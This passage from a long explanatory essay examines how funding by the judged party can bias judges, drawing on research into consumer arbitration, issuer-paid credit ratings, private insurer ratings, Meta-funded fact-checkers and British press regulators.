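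This doesn't rule out bias among the arbitrators. An arbitrator hoping for more work from a phone company that files hundreds of cases knows from the first day that it is a large customer, so any favour she shows it would look in the data like a lasting trait of the company. The authors also note that companies and their lawyers may have gathered their experience before 2010. They estimate that a consumer's chance of winning was nine percentage points lower when the company had already appeared before the same arbitrator, which is stronger evidence of bias. But even that could mean only that companies return to arbitrators whose honest views suit them, as Alder's lawyers did when they struck four names.

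Settlement could explain the gap without any bias. Suppose two companies each face 100 claims, 40 of them good and 60 bad, and the arbitrators decide every case correctly. One company fights every claim and loses 40 per cent. The other has an experienced legal department that recognises good claims and settles 30 of the 40. It goes to a hearing in the remaining 70 cases and loses ten, or 14 per cent. The resulting gap of 26 points is larger than the one in the draft. In the Association's data, 47 per cent of disputes settled and only 31 per cent reached an award, so this kind of sorting could have had a large effect.

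Weak claims can also create a repeat player. After the U.S. Supreme Court allowed companies to rule out class actions in their arbitration clauses, some lawyers filed large numbers of separate claims against the same company. According to the abstract of the 2015 study, reprinted in Disputing's *After the Revolution*, these lawyers inadvertently turned some corporations into "extreme" repeat players. In the 2019 draft, consumers whose law firms appeared most often did worse than those with no lawyer at all, which the authors trace to a single bogus debt business that filed numerous baseless cases. If claims like these cluster around certain companies, those companies' win rates will rise for reasons unrelated to the arbitrators.

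The base-rate problem with the National Arbitration Forum's figures also affects the studies of repeat players. The law professor Stephen Ware has argued that companies that litigate often may do better in court as well, perhaps by a wider margin. The studies show that the largest companies win more, but they cover only how cases ended, not why, and the possible explanations would call for quite different responses. The securities study avoids most of these problems because it compares arbitrators whom the same two parties could have chosen for the same case. But it covers only one industry, with large claims and specialist lawyers that most consumers lack.

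### Arbitrators whom one side appoints

When the parties choose an arbitrator from a list, the weaker party can at least strike names at random. Some lenders' contracts have gone further and let the lender appoint the arbitrator alone, which in the model amounts to the lender striking every name but one.

One arbitrator handled 4,155 of Axis Bank's disputes in India in five years, or more than three every working day, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court shocked to find one arbitrator handled Axis Bank's 4,155 arbitrations* (October 2026). The bank disclosed the number when judges asked for it during an appeal by Shikha Ghosh, who had borrowed about 1.67 million rupees from the bank in 2019. The bank later said she had defaulted, took the dispute to arbitration and won. Ghosh appealed to the Delhi High Court, saying that nobody had properly notified her of the proceedings and that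 the arbitrator had ruled without her knowledge. The bank also disclosed that sole arbitrators appointed in the same way had made 76,000 awards in its disputes across India.

The judges called this the "tip of the iceberg". They said that thousands of appointments by one party, without proper declarations from the arbitrator, raised justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's independence. They ordered Axis to explain how it had let this happen and told the Reserve Bank of India to caution other lenders. As in *Tumey* and *Caperton*, nobody had to show that any ruling was wrong.

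The Supreme Court of India had already ruled against appointments of this kind, but a ban is easy to evade when few borrowers go to court. In *D S Textiles vs IIFL Finance Limited* (2026), another Indian court described how, when somebody challenges an appointment, the party that made it offers in court to withdraw the arbitration. By then the arbitrator has typically issued a rapid interim order attaching the other side's bank accounts. The lender gives up that case and continues as before against borrowers who didn't hire a lawyer.

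Even financial companies can struggle to undo such an appointment. In the Supreme Court of India case *Arth Micro Finance Private Ltd vs Shivalik Small Finance Bank Ltd* (2026), Arth had objected that the arbitrators had close links with the bank. The arbitrators went ahead and made three interim orders against Arth, and the High Court dismissed its appeal as too late. Choudhury reports in *Arbitration may rhyme with "arbitrary" but arbitral proceedings can't be arbitrary* that the Supreme Court set the appointment aside, finding bias and a lack of consent. Few people with a personal loan could take a case to the country's highest court, as Arth did.

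### Choosing the provider

Strikes and rankings work only within one provider's roster. A company that dislikes the whole roster can name a different provider in its next contract, much as a bond issuer can switch rating agencies. Consumers have no say in that choice, so a provider competing for contracts is like an arbitrator whom only companies can strike. There is little research on the effects of this choice. Talesh and Alter observe that studies usually examine one arbitration system or compare one with the courts, and that comparisons between systems are strikingly absent.

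Disputes over domain names are an exception, because the choice of provider is open and the rulings are public. Anyone who registers a .com address accepts a procedure set by ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system. A trademark owner who believes that someone registered a name in bad faith can file a complaint with any provider ICANN has approved, and the person who registered the name has no say in the choice.

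In 2001 the Canadian law professor Michael Geist published *Fair.com?*, a study of these domain-name rulings. Complainants had won about 82 per cent of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83 per cent at the National Arbitration Forum, the two largest providers, but only 63 per cent at eResolution, a smaller Canadian provider that closed later that year. They won 83 per cent of cases when the provider picked a single panelist, and 60 per cent before panels of three, where both parties have a say in the choice. At the Forum, six people had decided more than half of the single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94 per cent of the cases those six decided.

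A reply written for the International Trademark Association argued that Geist had mistaken the effect of unanswered complaints for bias. Many people who register a famous brand's name never respond, and they lose. Someone who pays half the cost of a three-member panel has decided to contest the complaint and probably has a better case. This is a good explanation for much of the gap in outcomes between one-member and three-member panels. It is a weaker explanation for why six panelists, out of a roster of more than a hundred, heard half of the Forum's cases. If the Forum had assigned cases evenly, those six would have heard about one in twenty.

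The gap between providers is harder to interpret because nobody assigned complaints to them at random. If complainants with weak cases shop most carefully, a provider that favours complainants will attract weak cases, and complainants' win rate there will understate how much it favours them. eResolution's closure fits the theory that providers must please whoever chooses them, but small companies close for many reasons.

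Companies that issue parking charges on private land in Britain indirectly choose who hears appeals against those charges when they join a trade association. A company needs data from the government's vehicle register to identify a car's keeper, and it can get the data only if it belongs to an accredited association. There have been two, the British Parking Association and the International Parking Community, each with its own appeals service. The company's fees help to pay for its association's service, and motorists must use that service to appeal.

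Motorists have won appeals much more often at the British Parking Association's service, POPLA, than at its rival, the Independent Appeals Service. Part of the gap may reflect differences in the companies and car parks involved, and totals of successful appeals can include those the company didn't contest. Whatever the cause, an association that wants more parking companies as members has a reason not to have the more generous appeals service. In 2019 Parliament gave ministers the power to set up a single appeals service, which would end this competition.

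A change of provider can also bring new rules. For years Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, sent customers' disputes to JAMS. In 2021 it switched to New Era ADR, a start-up with a special procedure for large groups of similar claims. The arbitrator would decide a few test cases, then apply those rulings to the remaining customers, who could not take part in the test cases. Ticket buyers who accused the company of overcharging asked the courts not to enforce the arbitration clause, and in Heckman v. Live Nation (2024) the Ninth Circuit held that the clause was unconscionable under California law.

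Live Nation had a legitimate reason to look for cheaper arbitration. If a law firm filed 5,000 claims at once at the American Arbitration Association's ordinary consumer rates, the company would owe about $8.9 million in filing and case management fees before anyone had considered whether a single claim was sound, and a lawyer with weak claims could use that bill to extract a settlement. But New Era's procedure did more than reduce fees. It could bind customers to the results of hearings they knew nothing about, and only Live Nation, which picked New Era, had meaningfully agreed to it. The ruling stopped Live Nation from using its New Era clause against Heckman's group but left it free to look for another provider.

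## Credit ratings paid for by the companies being rated

A company that sells bonds can, roughly speaking, sound out several rating agencies, then hire and pay the most favourable one. A trademark owner can choose the provider that rules on a domain name, but it can't sound out the panelists and pick the most favourable.

Agencies split most letter grades into three steps called notches, so BBB+ is one notch above BBB and two above BBB−. They do not promise that bonds of a given grade will default at a fixed rate, so a single rating is almost impossible to prove wrong. A BBB company that fails may have been unlucky, so errors show up only across hundreds of bonds over several years.

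Investors rely on ratings because few of them can study every borrower's accounts. Many pension funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, and regulators use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against losses. But ratings moved prices before any regulator used them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) studies the letter grades John Moody published for railroad bonds in 1909. Public information largely explained his grades, yet when he graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its price fell and its yield, the annual return it offered a buyer, rose.

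### How issuers came to pay

Moody sold his opinions to readers, and investors kept paying for ratings for about sixty years. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers let subscribers share copies of the agencies' manuals for free.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Safer companies or a stronger economy can't explain the rise, because either would have lifted Moody's ratings too.

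S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Issuers' yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved issuers $51,000 a year per bond in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably carried higher fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from being generous or the issuer had most reason to press for it. This counts against the more innocent explanation that companies told S&P more once they were its customers. The experiment can't show which level of ratings was right, because it compared S&P with Moody's, which was already charging issuers. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 or too generous afterwards.

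### Catering and shopping

An issuer can get a flattering rating through catering, where the agency inflates its rating to keep the issuer as a client, or through shopping, where the issuer collects several honest ratings and publishes only the best.

Suppose Alder Finance, the lender in Ruth's dispute, sells a bond that deserves BB+, the highest speculative grade. Every agency is honest, but each independently rates the bond one notch too high or one notch too low, with equal probability. If Alder asks one agency, it has an even chance of getting BBB−, which is investment grade. If it asks three and publishes the best rating, it misses investment grade only when all three rate the bond too low, which happens one time in eight. The published rating is then three-quarters of a notch too high on average.

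Real errors vary in size. Let X and Y be the errors of two agencies, each averaging zero and following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The higher of the two is

(X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

Suppose two agencies' ratings have independent errors, X and Y, that average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error in the higher rating equals the mean of X and Y plus half the gap between them. The mean of X and Y averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so the gap averages about 0.80 × 1.41σ, and the higher rating exceeds the truth by half of that, or 0.56σ, on average. For the best of three ratings, the figure is about 0.85σ. If σ is 1.5 notches, an issuer that asks three agencies and uses the best rating gains nearly 1.3 notches on average.

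The gain grows with σ, so issuers gain most from shopping when they sell complicated securities on which honest analysts disagree. It vanishes if the agencies all make the same mistake. Investors could correct for it by subtracting the 0.56σ or 0.85σ, but they would need to know how many agencies the issuer had asked, and issuers don't want to publicise the opinions they rejected. Disclosure rules are meant to give investors that information.

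An investor who sees a BBB− rating on Alder's bond can't tell whether an agency inflated it to please Alder (catering) or Alder chose the most favorable of several honest ratings (shopping). Penalties for dishonest ratings would do nothing about shopping. Shopping can also lead to catering, because an agency that keeps losing business to more lenient rivals can figure out why, much as arbitrators can figure out who is striking them.

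### Structured debt before 2008

The mortgage boom gave agencies customers who sold large numbers of complicated securities. Structured debt turns a pool of loans into bonds of differing safety, called tranches. If a bank pools $100 million of mortgages, the lowest tranche absorbs the first losses and the top tranche the last. Suppose that in an agency's model, losses almost never exceed $30 million. The agency can then rate the top $70 million AAA. Investors accept the lowest yield on AAA debt, so the bank makes more money if the agency rates the top $80 million AAA instead.

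In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are structured deals whose pools often contained tranches of earlier deals. They found that a leading agency frequently approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported, and that it made the largest adjustments to the deals for which the model allowed the least AAA debt. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met the agency's default standard for AA but not for AAA.

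The deals where analysts departed further from the model later suffered more severe downgrades. If the analysts had good reasons for their adjustments, such as knowing something the model missed, those deals should have held up as well as the rest.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments within a single agency. The ratings department rated new CDOs, which brought in fees, while the surveillance department monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and the difference was not explained by changes in the pool, delays between the two reports or the market's collapse in 2007. If the ratings department had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test.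 This comparison is close to the same-file test that nobody ran on the National Arbitration Forum.

Large customers also got better ratings than small ones. He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, found that agencies rated a larger share of a mortgage deal AAA when the issuer was large. When the market fell, tranches from large issuers dropped further in price, mainly those issued from 2004 to 2006. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, a later paper by the same economists, shows that buyers had partly anticipated this, since they demanded higher yields on large issuers' tranches in those years, even those rated AAA. Large issuers may have sold deals backed by worse loans, but ratings are supposed to account for loan quality.

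*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) distinguishes shopping from catering by comparing tranches with different numbers of ratings. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers were only shopping for ratings, the tranches with one rating should have been riskier, because the other agency may have refused to rate them AAA. The result suggests that shopping was not the only cause, though it doesn't rule it out as one cause. Investors paid extra for two ratings, which gave sellers of doubtful deals a reason to get both.

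Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reports that, over 30 years of Moody's data, 1.8 per cent of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 27.2 per cent of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) records that Citigroup alone had written down $34.1 billion on CDOs built from asset-backed securities by October 2008.

Issuer payments can't fully explain the failure of the structured-debt ratings, because issuers paid for the corporate ratings too, and those held up. The agencies also misjudged how many borrowers would default together, and lenders had stopped checking borrowers carefully. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) examines whether structured debt could have met the AAA standard even if nobody had wanted to inflate the ratings. But model error alone would not explain why large issuers got better terms, or why two departments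 of one agency made different assumptions about the same deals.

### Owners and long-standing customers

Moody's became a public company in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 per cent of it, and both also held large stakes in companies that Moody's rated. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found that Moody's rated those companies' bonds more favourably than S&P did. The gap was wider the larger the stake and the longer the investors had held it.

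The three researchers checked whether Moody's ratings were more informative and found that this did not account for the result. They checked because good investors pick good companies, and Moody's might have noticed the companies' quality before S&P did. They had no evidence that either shareholder had asked Moody's for anything. Like Accretive in the Forum's case, the shareholders stood to gain from the decisions as well as from the fees. The evidence is stronger here because S&P had rated the same companies, while the Forum's awards have no comparable second opinion.

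Studies also link better ratings to higher fees and longer relationships with the agency. *Rating Agency Fees* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2023) used the actual fees that Texas cities and other public borrowers paid to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Borrowers that paid more than expected got better ratings, after allowing for credit risk and the complexity of the bond. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies. If those ratings reflected favorable information the agency had learned over time, the companies should have defaulted less often, but they did not.

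### The case for letting issuers pay

When issuers pay, everyone else can read the ratings for free. A small saver sees the same grades as a large fund, and anyone can later check the grades against defaults. Most of the research above depended on ratings being public. An agency funded by subscriptions has to withhold its ratings from non-subscribers.

The agencies' main defence is that they need to protect their reputation. A rating is worth buying only if investors believe it, so inflating one client's rating risks the income from all the others. If an agency's reputation is worth $1 billion in future profits, inflating a rating for a client who brings in $100,000 is profitable only if the chance of losing that reputation is below one in 10,000. For a bank that brings in $50 million from structured deals, the threshold is one in 20. Consistent with the record before 2008, reputation should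 therefore do more to prevent inflated ratings on ordinary corporate bonds, where each client is a small part of the business, than on structured deals, where a few banks supply most of the business.

These calculations assume that exposure would destroy the agency's business. But in 2011, after the worst failure in the industry's history, Moody's, S&P and Fitch still dominated a $43 trillion debt market, as Treasury & Risk reported. Many investors have to use ratings from recognised agencies, whatever they think of those agencies, and there are few to choose from.

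The Progressive Policy Institute notes that even in the mortgage and CDO markets, securities with higher ratings defaulted less over the following ten years than those with lower ones. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities sensibly, but it is little evidence of whether they inflated the ratings. An agency that raised every rating by three notches would preserve the ranking while letting buyers and regulators treat speculative debt as investment grade.

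In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) found that Rapid Ratings, a subscriber-paid agency, had higher accuracy ratios than Moody's, meaning it was better at giving its lowest ratings to the companies that later defaulted. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to reflect default risk, even after adjusting for the agency's dislike of frequent changes. The two agencies differ in more than who pays them, however, so payment may not explain the gap. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three issuer-paid agencies with the investor-paid Egan-Jones. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

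Investors can also want inflated ratings. An insurer or fund that must hold safe bonds can earn a higher yield without breaking its rules by buying a risky bond with a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

### The settlements of 2015 and 2017

The law might deter inflated ratings if reputation does not. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, accusing it of inflating ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs while telling investors that its ratings were objective and independent. S&P's lawyers argued that such statements were "puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on, but a federal judge let the case proceed. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half to the department and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's settled similar claims in January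 2017 for nearly $864 million.

Neither company admitted breaking the law, but both signed statements of facts. S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models and that it had kept issuing positive ratings even as it became more aware of problems with the securities. Moody's acknowledged rating some products by a more lenient standard than the one it had published. As in Minnesota's case against the Forum, the government based its case on what the companies had told the public.

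The two settlements total about $2.2 billion, under 7 per cent of Citigroup's CDO write-downs, and came at least eight years after most of the ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) cites critics who doubt that lost reputation or regulatory penalties deter the agencies enough, and presents the settlements as consistent with that concern. Congress considered having a board assign agencies to structured deals instead of letting issuers choose them, but the regulator never put this into effect.

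### Private ratings for insurers

Since 2018 the same argument has shifted to life insurers, which invest customers' premiums mainly in bonds. An insurer must hold capital against each bond, and the amount depends on the bond's rating. A $100 million bond rated BBB requires about $1.5 million, less than half as much as one rated BB+ or BB, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. For this purpose a private letter rating, which an agency gives only to the issuer or a few investors, counts the same as a public one. Life insurers' privately rated holdings reached about $481 billion at the end of 2025, or 12 per cent of their rated credit, up from under 2 per cent in 2018. Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS issue most of the ratings.

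A reform meant to make insurers safer helped private ratings spread. Before 2021, AAA and A− bonds carried the same capital charge of 0.39 per cent, so insurers had a reason to buy A− bonds for their higher yield. The new schedule charges 0.16 per cent for AAA and 1.02 per cent for A−. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the insurers that lost most from the change moved furthest into privately rated bonds, which yielded about 95 basis points more than public ones with the same grade. The reform appeared to make the most affected insurers' portfolios safer, but correcting for inflated private ratings removed about half of that improvement.

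The evidence of inflated ratings comes from comparing bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. A privately rated bond carried a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower than a comparable publicly rated one. That average gap is larger than the whole charge on a BBB bond, so it must come largely from companies with weak credit, where charges rise steeply towards 30 per cent.

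A higher yield alone doesn't prove that a rating is too generous, because private bonds are hard to sell and buyers want compensation for that. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separated default risk from the difficulty of selling by counting defaults. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at 0.43 per cent a year, against 0.09 per cent for publicly rated ones. After allowing for other differences, the paper estimated that private ratings were inflated by about one notch across all bonds and three notches for investment grade. Difficulty of selling accounted for much of the remaining yield gap.

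They also found that buyers had already demanded a fair return for the extra risk, since having a private rating no longer helped to predict default once they took a bond's yield into account. But the inflated grade let insurers hold too little capital for that risk, which left policyholders who depend on the insurer to be solvent in thirty years less protected. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) shows in a theoretical model that trading disciplines rating agencies because market prices expose their mistakes. Private ratings largely escape that discipline because outsiders rarely see them and many of the bonds seldom trade.

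Li, Oh and Ricciardi, of Columbia Business School, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as public ones with the same grade, a difference they equated to two or three rating notches. They estimated that accurate ratings would require the industry to hold about $4.5 billion more capital.

KBRA, which earns fees from these ratings, published a reply. In it, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) objected that the Columbia researchers had counted accounting write-downs instead of defaults and had treated a one-dollar write-down like one of several million. They also calculated that the missing capital was only about 0.5 per cent of what the industry held. That is a fair point about the danger to the industry as a whole, but an industry-wide figure can hide large differences between insurers. Six insurers had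 private ratings on more than half of their bonds at the end of 2024.

Cox and colleagues also noted that the strongest Columbia results came from speculative-grade bonds, which make up about a tenth of the private portfolio. The Chicago economists instead found clear inflation in the safer grades and none in the riskier ones. The results may differ because the two teams measured failure differently, or because failures are still rare. The Chicago data contain only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. Both teams found that private ratings are too high on average, but it is not yet clear which grades are inflated.

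The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, had made a more direct comparison in a report that it withdrew after the industry objected. Its staff, who earn nothing from a high grade, had rated 109 securities that later received private ratings, and the private ratings averaged three notches higher. This figure probably overstates the typical gap, because insurers unhappy with the staff's grade had the most reason to seek another. But seeking another rating for that reason would be ratings shopping, which inflates the ratings used in capital rules just as catering does.

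Having too few analysts can also weaken ratings, even without pressure from clients. In July 2025 the Senate Banking Committee asked Egan-Jones about its methods, citing reports that some 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private credit investments. That is an average of at least 150 each, which leaves little time for any one of them.

In August 2024 the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. This power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA reported a delay. The NAIC has since been working on a process for testing agencies' ratings that could bar agencies with persistent problems. In September 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported further checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance.

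## Fact-checkers, press regulators and platform appeal bodies funded by those they judge

A company that dislikes the rulings of a fact-checker, press regulator or appeal body can sometimes stop paying for rulings altogether, which goes further than taking its next bond to another agency because it dislikes its credit rating. Few others want to pay for this work, so the organisations that do it often depend on one or two funders.

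### Meta's fact-checking programme

In December 2016 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, began paying news organisations and specialist groups to check posts on the site. Fact-checkers picked posts from a queue that Meta compiled using its software and users' reports, or found their own. They published an article explaining the evidence and gave the post a rating, such as "false", "altered" or "missing context". Meta then labelled the post and showed it to fewer people. It could also cut the reach and advertising income of pages that kept sharing false material. Meta generally paid for each fact-check, up to a limit.

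Meta accepted only fact-checkers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida. The network's code requires members to disclose their owners and funders and to document each check so that others can repeat it. The network also gives its members grants, partly with money from platforms, including $13.2 million from Google and YouTube in 2022.

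Meta's payments became fact-checkers' largest source of income. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, puts Meta's average share of their revenue at 45.5 per cent in 2024 and 34.3 per cent in 2025. These shares are approximate, since the 2025 averages across all sources total about 128 per cent. Of the 85 organisations that answered a question about their dependence on Meta, 37.7 per cent got more than half their revenue from it, and 21.2 per cent got more than three-quarters.

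Meta had no stake in most of the fact-checkers' ratings, such as those of claims that lemon juice cures cancer. It did have an interest in ratings that angered its advertisers or the politicians who could regulate it, and the best-known disputes are about those ratings.

In 2019 Science Feedback, a French organisation, rated as false a claim by Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, that abortion is never medically necessary. Four Republican senators complained to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that two doctors who had helped with the check had ties to abortion-rights groups. Facebook lifted its penalty on Live Action while the International Fact-Checking Network investigated. The network faulted Science Feedback for not telling readers about those ties.

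A former managing editor of Snopes, one of Facebook's first fact-checking partners, told The Guardian in 2018 that Facebook seemed to be pushing fact-checkers to prioritise false stories that hurt its advertisers. Facebook denied it, and Snopes left the programme a few weeks later. In 2020 NBC News reported that Facebook staff had removed penalties from conservative pages that had repeatedly shared false posts. Facebook replied that fact-checkers decided the ratings and it was responsible for the penalties.

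In these disputes, the alleged pressure concerned which posts fact-checkers reviewed or what Meta did after the verdict. None shows a fact-checker changing a verdict to please Meta, though that doesn't prove it never happened. A fact-checker worried about renewing a contract can also avoid an awkward claim, which leaves no verdict to examine.

Meta's influence over the subject matter is easier to establish because it was written into the programme's rules. Partners could not rate what politicians posted in their own words, since Meta did not think it should referee political debate. If a shopkeeper posted a false claim about a vaccine, Meta might label it and show it to fewer people, but a senator could post the same words without either penalty. Meta could reasonably defend the policy on the grounds that voters should be able to see what politicians say, but it also spared the company arguments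 with the people best placed to regulate it.

### What happened when the money went

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Partners in other countries kept their contracts but now knew that Meta could end those too. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* found that nearly 160 projects, about a third of all active fact-checkers, had been taking part in the programme.

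Other funders cut back in the same year. The closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, reduced spending on journalism in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, TikTok's fact-checking programme fell from 11.9 to 5.1 per cent of organisations' average revenue. The share of organisations that had reduced their full-time staff rose from 14.9 per cent in 2024 to 38.3 per cent in 2025, when three-quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

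Most fact-checkers have survived so far. PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, reported that 437 organisations were active worldwide in mid-2026, only 27 fewer than at the peak in 2024. PolitiFact had been one of Meta's American partners. INMA's *Everyone Needs a Fact-Checker* describes how it replaced the lost income with other work, such as training journalists, and ended 2025 with nearly $3 million in revenue. A small organisation that gets three-quarters of its income from Meta would find that income much harder to replace.

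Funding also seems to affect what fact-checkers cover. Fewer organisations covered each topic in the survey in 2025 than in 2024. The share checking claims about climate science fell from 75.2 to 55.5 per cent, and the share checking historical claims from 59.9 to 40.1 per cent. The network could not say whether organisations had run short of staff or chosen to specialise, but one would expect such declines when organisations lose staff.

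Another change fits Meta's rules more closely. The share of organisations working mostly on non-political falsehoods fell from 31.4 to 24.1 per cent, while the share working mostly on political claims rose from 11 to 19 per cent. If Meta's money had been drawing fact-checkers towards viral posts and away from politicians, withdrawing it would have caused this shift. But the share of organisations in the programme fell by only about five percentage points, so Meta's withdrawal probably explains only part of the change.

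### The charge that donors make fact-checkers partisan

Grants have replaced Meta as fact-checkers' largest source of income, at about 46 per cent of average revenue. When Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme, he called fact-checkers "too politically biased". Critics on the American right blame donors for the alleged bias. They point out that the International Fact-Checking Network's early funders included the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy, and that Republicans get more false ratings than Democrats.

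The count of ratings has the same weakness as the win rates in debt arbitration. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and one party's politicians may have said more false things during the period.

Lee and colleagues (2023) largely avoided this problem by comparing how Snopes and PolitiFact had rated the same 749 claims. After allowing for differences in the rating scales, the researchers found only one real conflict. Verdicts that agree this often are probably not arbitrary. But both organisations are American newsrooms with similar sources of funding, so they could agree because they share a bias.

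Judges with no donors provide a better check. On X, users write notes on misleading posts, and the software publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Meta copied this system when it dropped its fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that these notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. It is therefore hard to argue that donors created the imbalance in fact-checks, though they could still have made it larger.

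Grants probably influence which subjects fact-checkers cover more than they influence the verdicts. A foundation that cares about climate change pays for checks of climate claims, and usually says so openly. Each verdict may be right, but the published work as a whole still reflects donors' concerns. The same would be true if a conservative foundation paid for checks of claims about voter fraud.

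### Two British press regulators

One of Britain's two press regulators is funded by the newspapers it regulates, and the other was set up largely with money from a man those newspapers had written about.

The British press regulators Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) and Impress both grew out of the Leveson inquiry, which the government called in 2011 over phone hacking by reporters at the News of the World. Leveson recommended that the press regulate itself through a body independent of editors and ministers, and that an outside body check whether the regulator met the required standards. A Royal Charter created the Press Recognition Panel to do the checking. Most national newspapers refused to take part, and in 2014 their owners launched IPSO, which has never applied for recognition. Impress, which is smaller, did apply, and the panel recognised it in October 2016.

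Impress depended on money from Max Mosley, the former head of world motor sport's governing body. In 2008 the News of the World published a story about his sex life based on secretly filmed footage, and a judge awarded him £60,000 for the invasion of privacy. He then campaigned for tighter regulation of the press. His family's charity agreed to give £3.8 million over several years to the Independent Press Regulation Trust, another charity, which passed the money to Impress.

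The publishers had a practical reason to object in 2016, because a man with a grievance against them was funding a body that might expose them to legal costs. Once a recognised regulator existed, section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 would have let a judge order a newspaper that had refused to join one to pay both sides' costs in a libel or privacy case, even if the newspaper won. Ministers never brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

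The News Media Association, the publishers' trade body, asked the High Court to quash Impress's recognition. It argued that a self-regulator had to be set up and financed by the industry, and that a body dependent on Mosley's money was neither the industry's own nor independent. Two judges dismissed the case in October 2017. They did not read the Charter as barring money from outside the industry, and they accepted the panel's view that the grant agreements left Mosley unable to influence Impress. As in *Caperton*, the court relied on observable facts, in this case what the agreements allowed the funder to do.

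The arrangement protected individual rulings fairly well. Mosley's charity had committed the money in advance, a second charity stood between him and the regulator, and the newspapers he had most reason to dislike had not joined, so Impress had no complaints about them to decide. The arrangement offered less protection when the funding came up for renewal, because no other donor was ready to give as much.

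Impress's choice of staff and board members was another weak point. In 2017 an internal review found that its chief executive and some board members had broken its standards by sharing hostile social media posts about national newspapers. Mosley didn't need to ask for people with these views, because people who share a donor's views are more likely to want to run a body he pays for.

IPSO's members fund it with a levy they pay through the Regulatory Funding Company. The publishers control that company, which agrees IPSO's budget and has a say in changes to its rules. Editors also hold most seats on the committee that writes the code of conduct IPSO enforces.

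Complaints go to a different committee, most of whose members have no ties to the press. A publisher's levy does not depend on the rulings, and the committee has ruled against some of the largest payers. In 2016 it found that The Sun's front-page headline "Queen backs Brexit" was significantly misleading.

IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but only after a formal investigation into the publisher's standards. A review that IPSO commissioned in 2023 judged it independent and effective, although IPSO had not opened a single standards investigation in more than eight years. Perhaps no publisher's conduct had been bad enough, but a regulator whose members help to set its budget and rules also has little reason to look for a case that could lead to a fine.

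The publishers can also leave. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, then the owner of the Daily Express, stopped paying towards the Press Complaints Commission, IPSO's predecessor, and the Commission stopped dealing with complaints about the company's newspapers. IPSO binds its members by contract, which makes leaving harder, but the Guardian and the Financial Times never joined and handle complaints themselves. Impress was more independent of publishers than IPSO but regulated very few large newspapers.

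### Meta's Oversight Board

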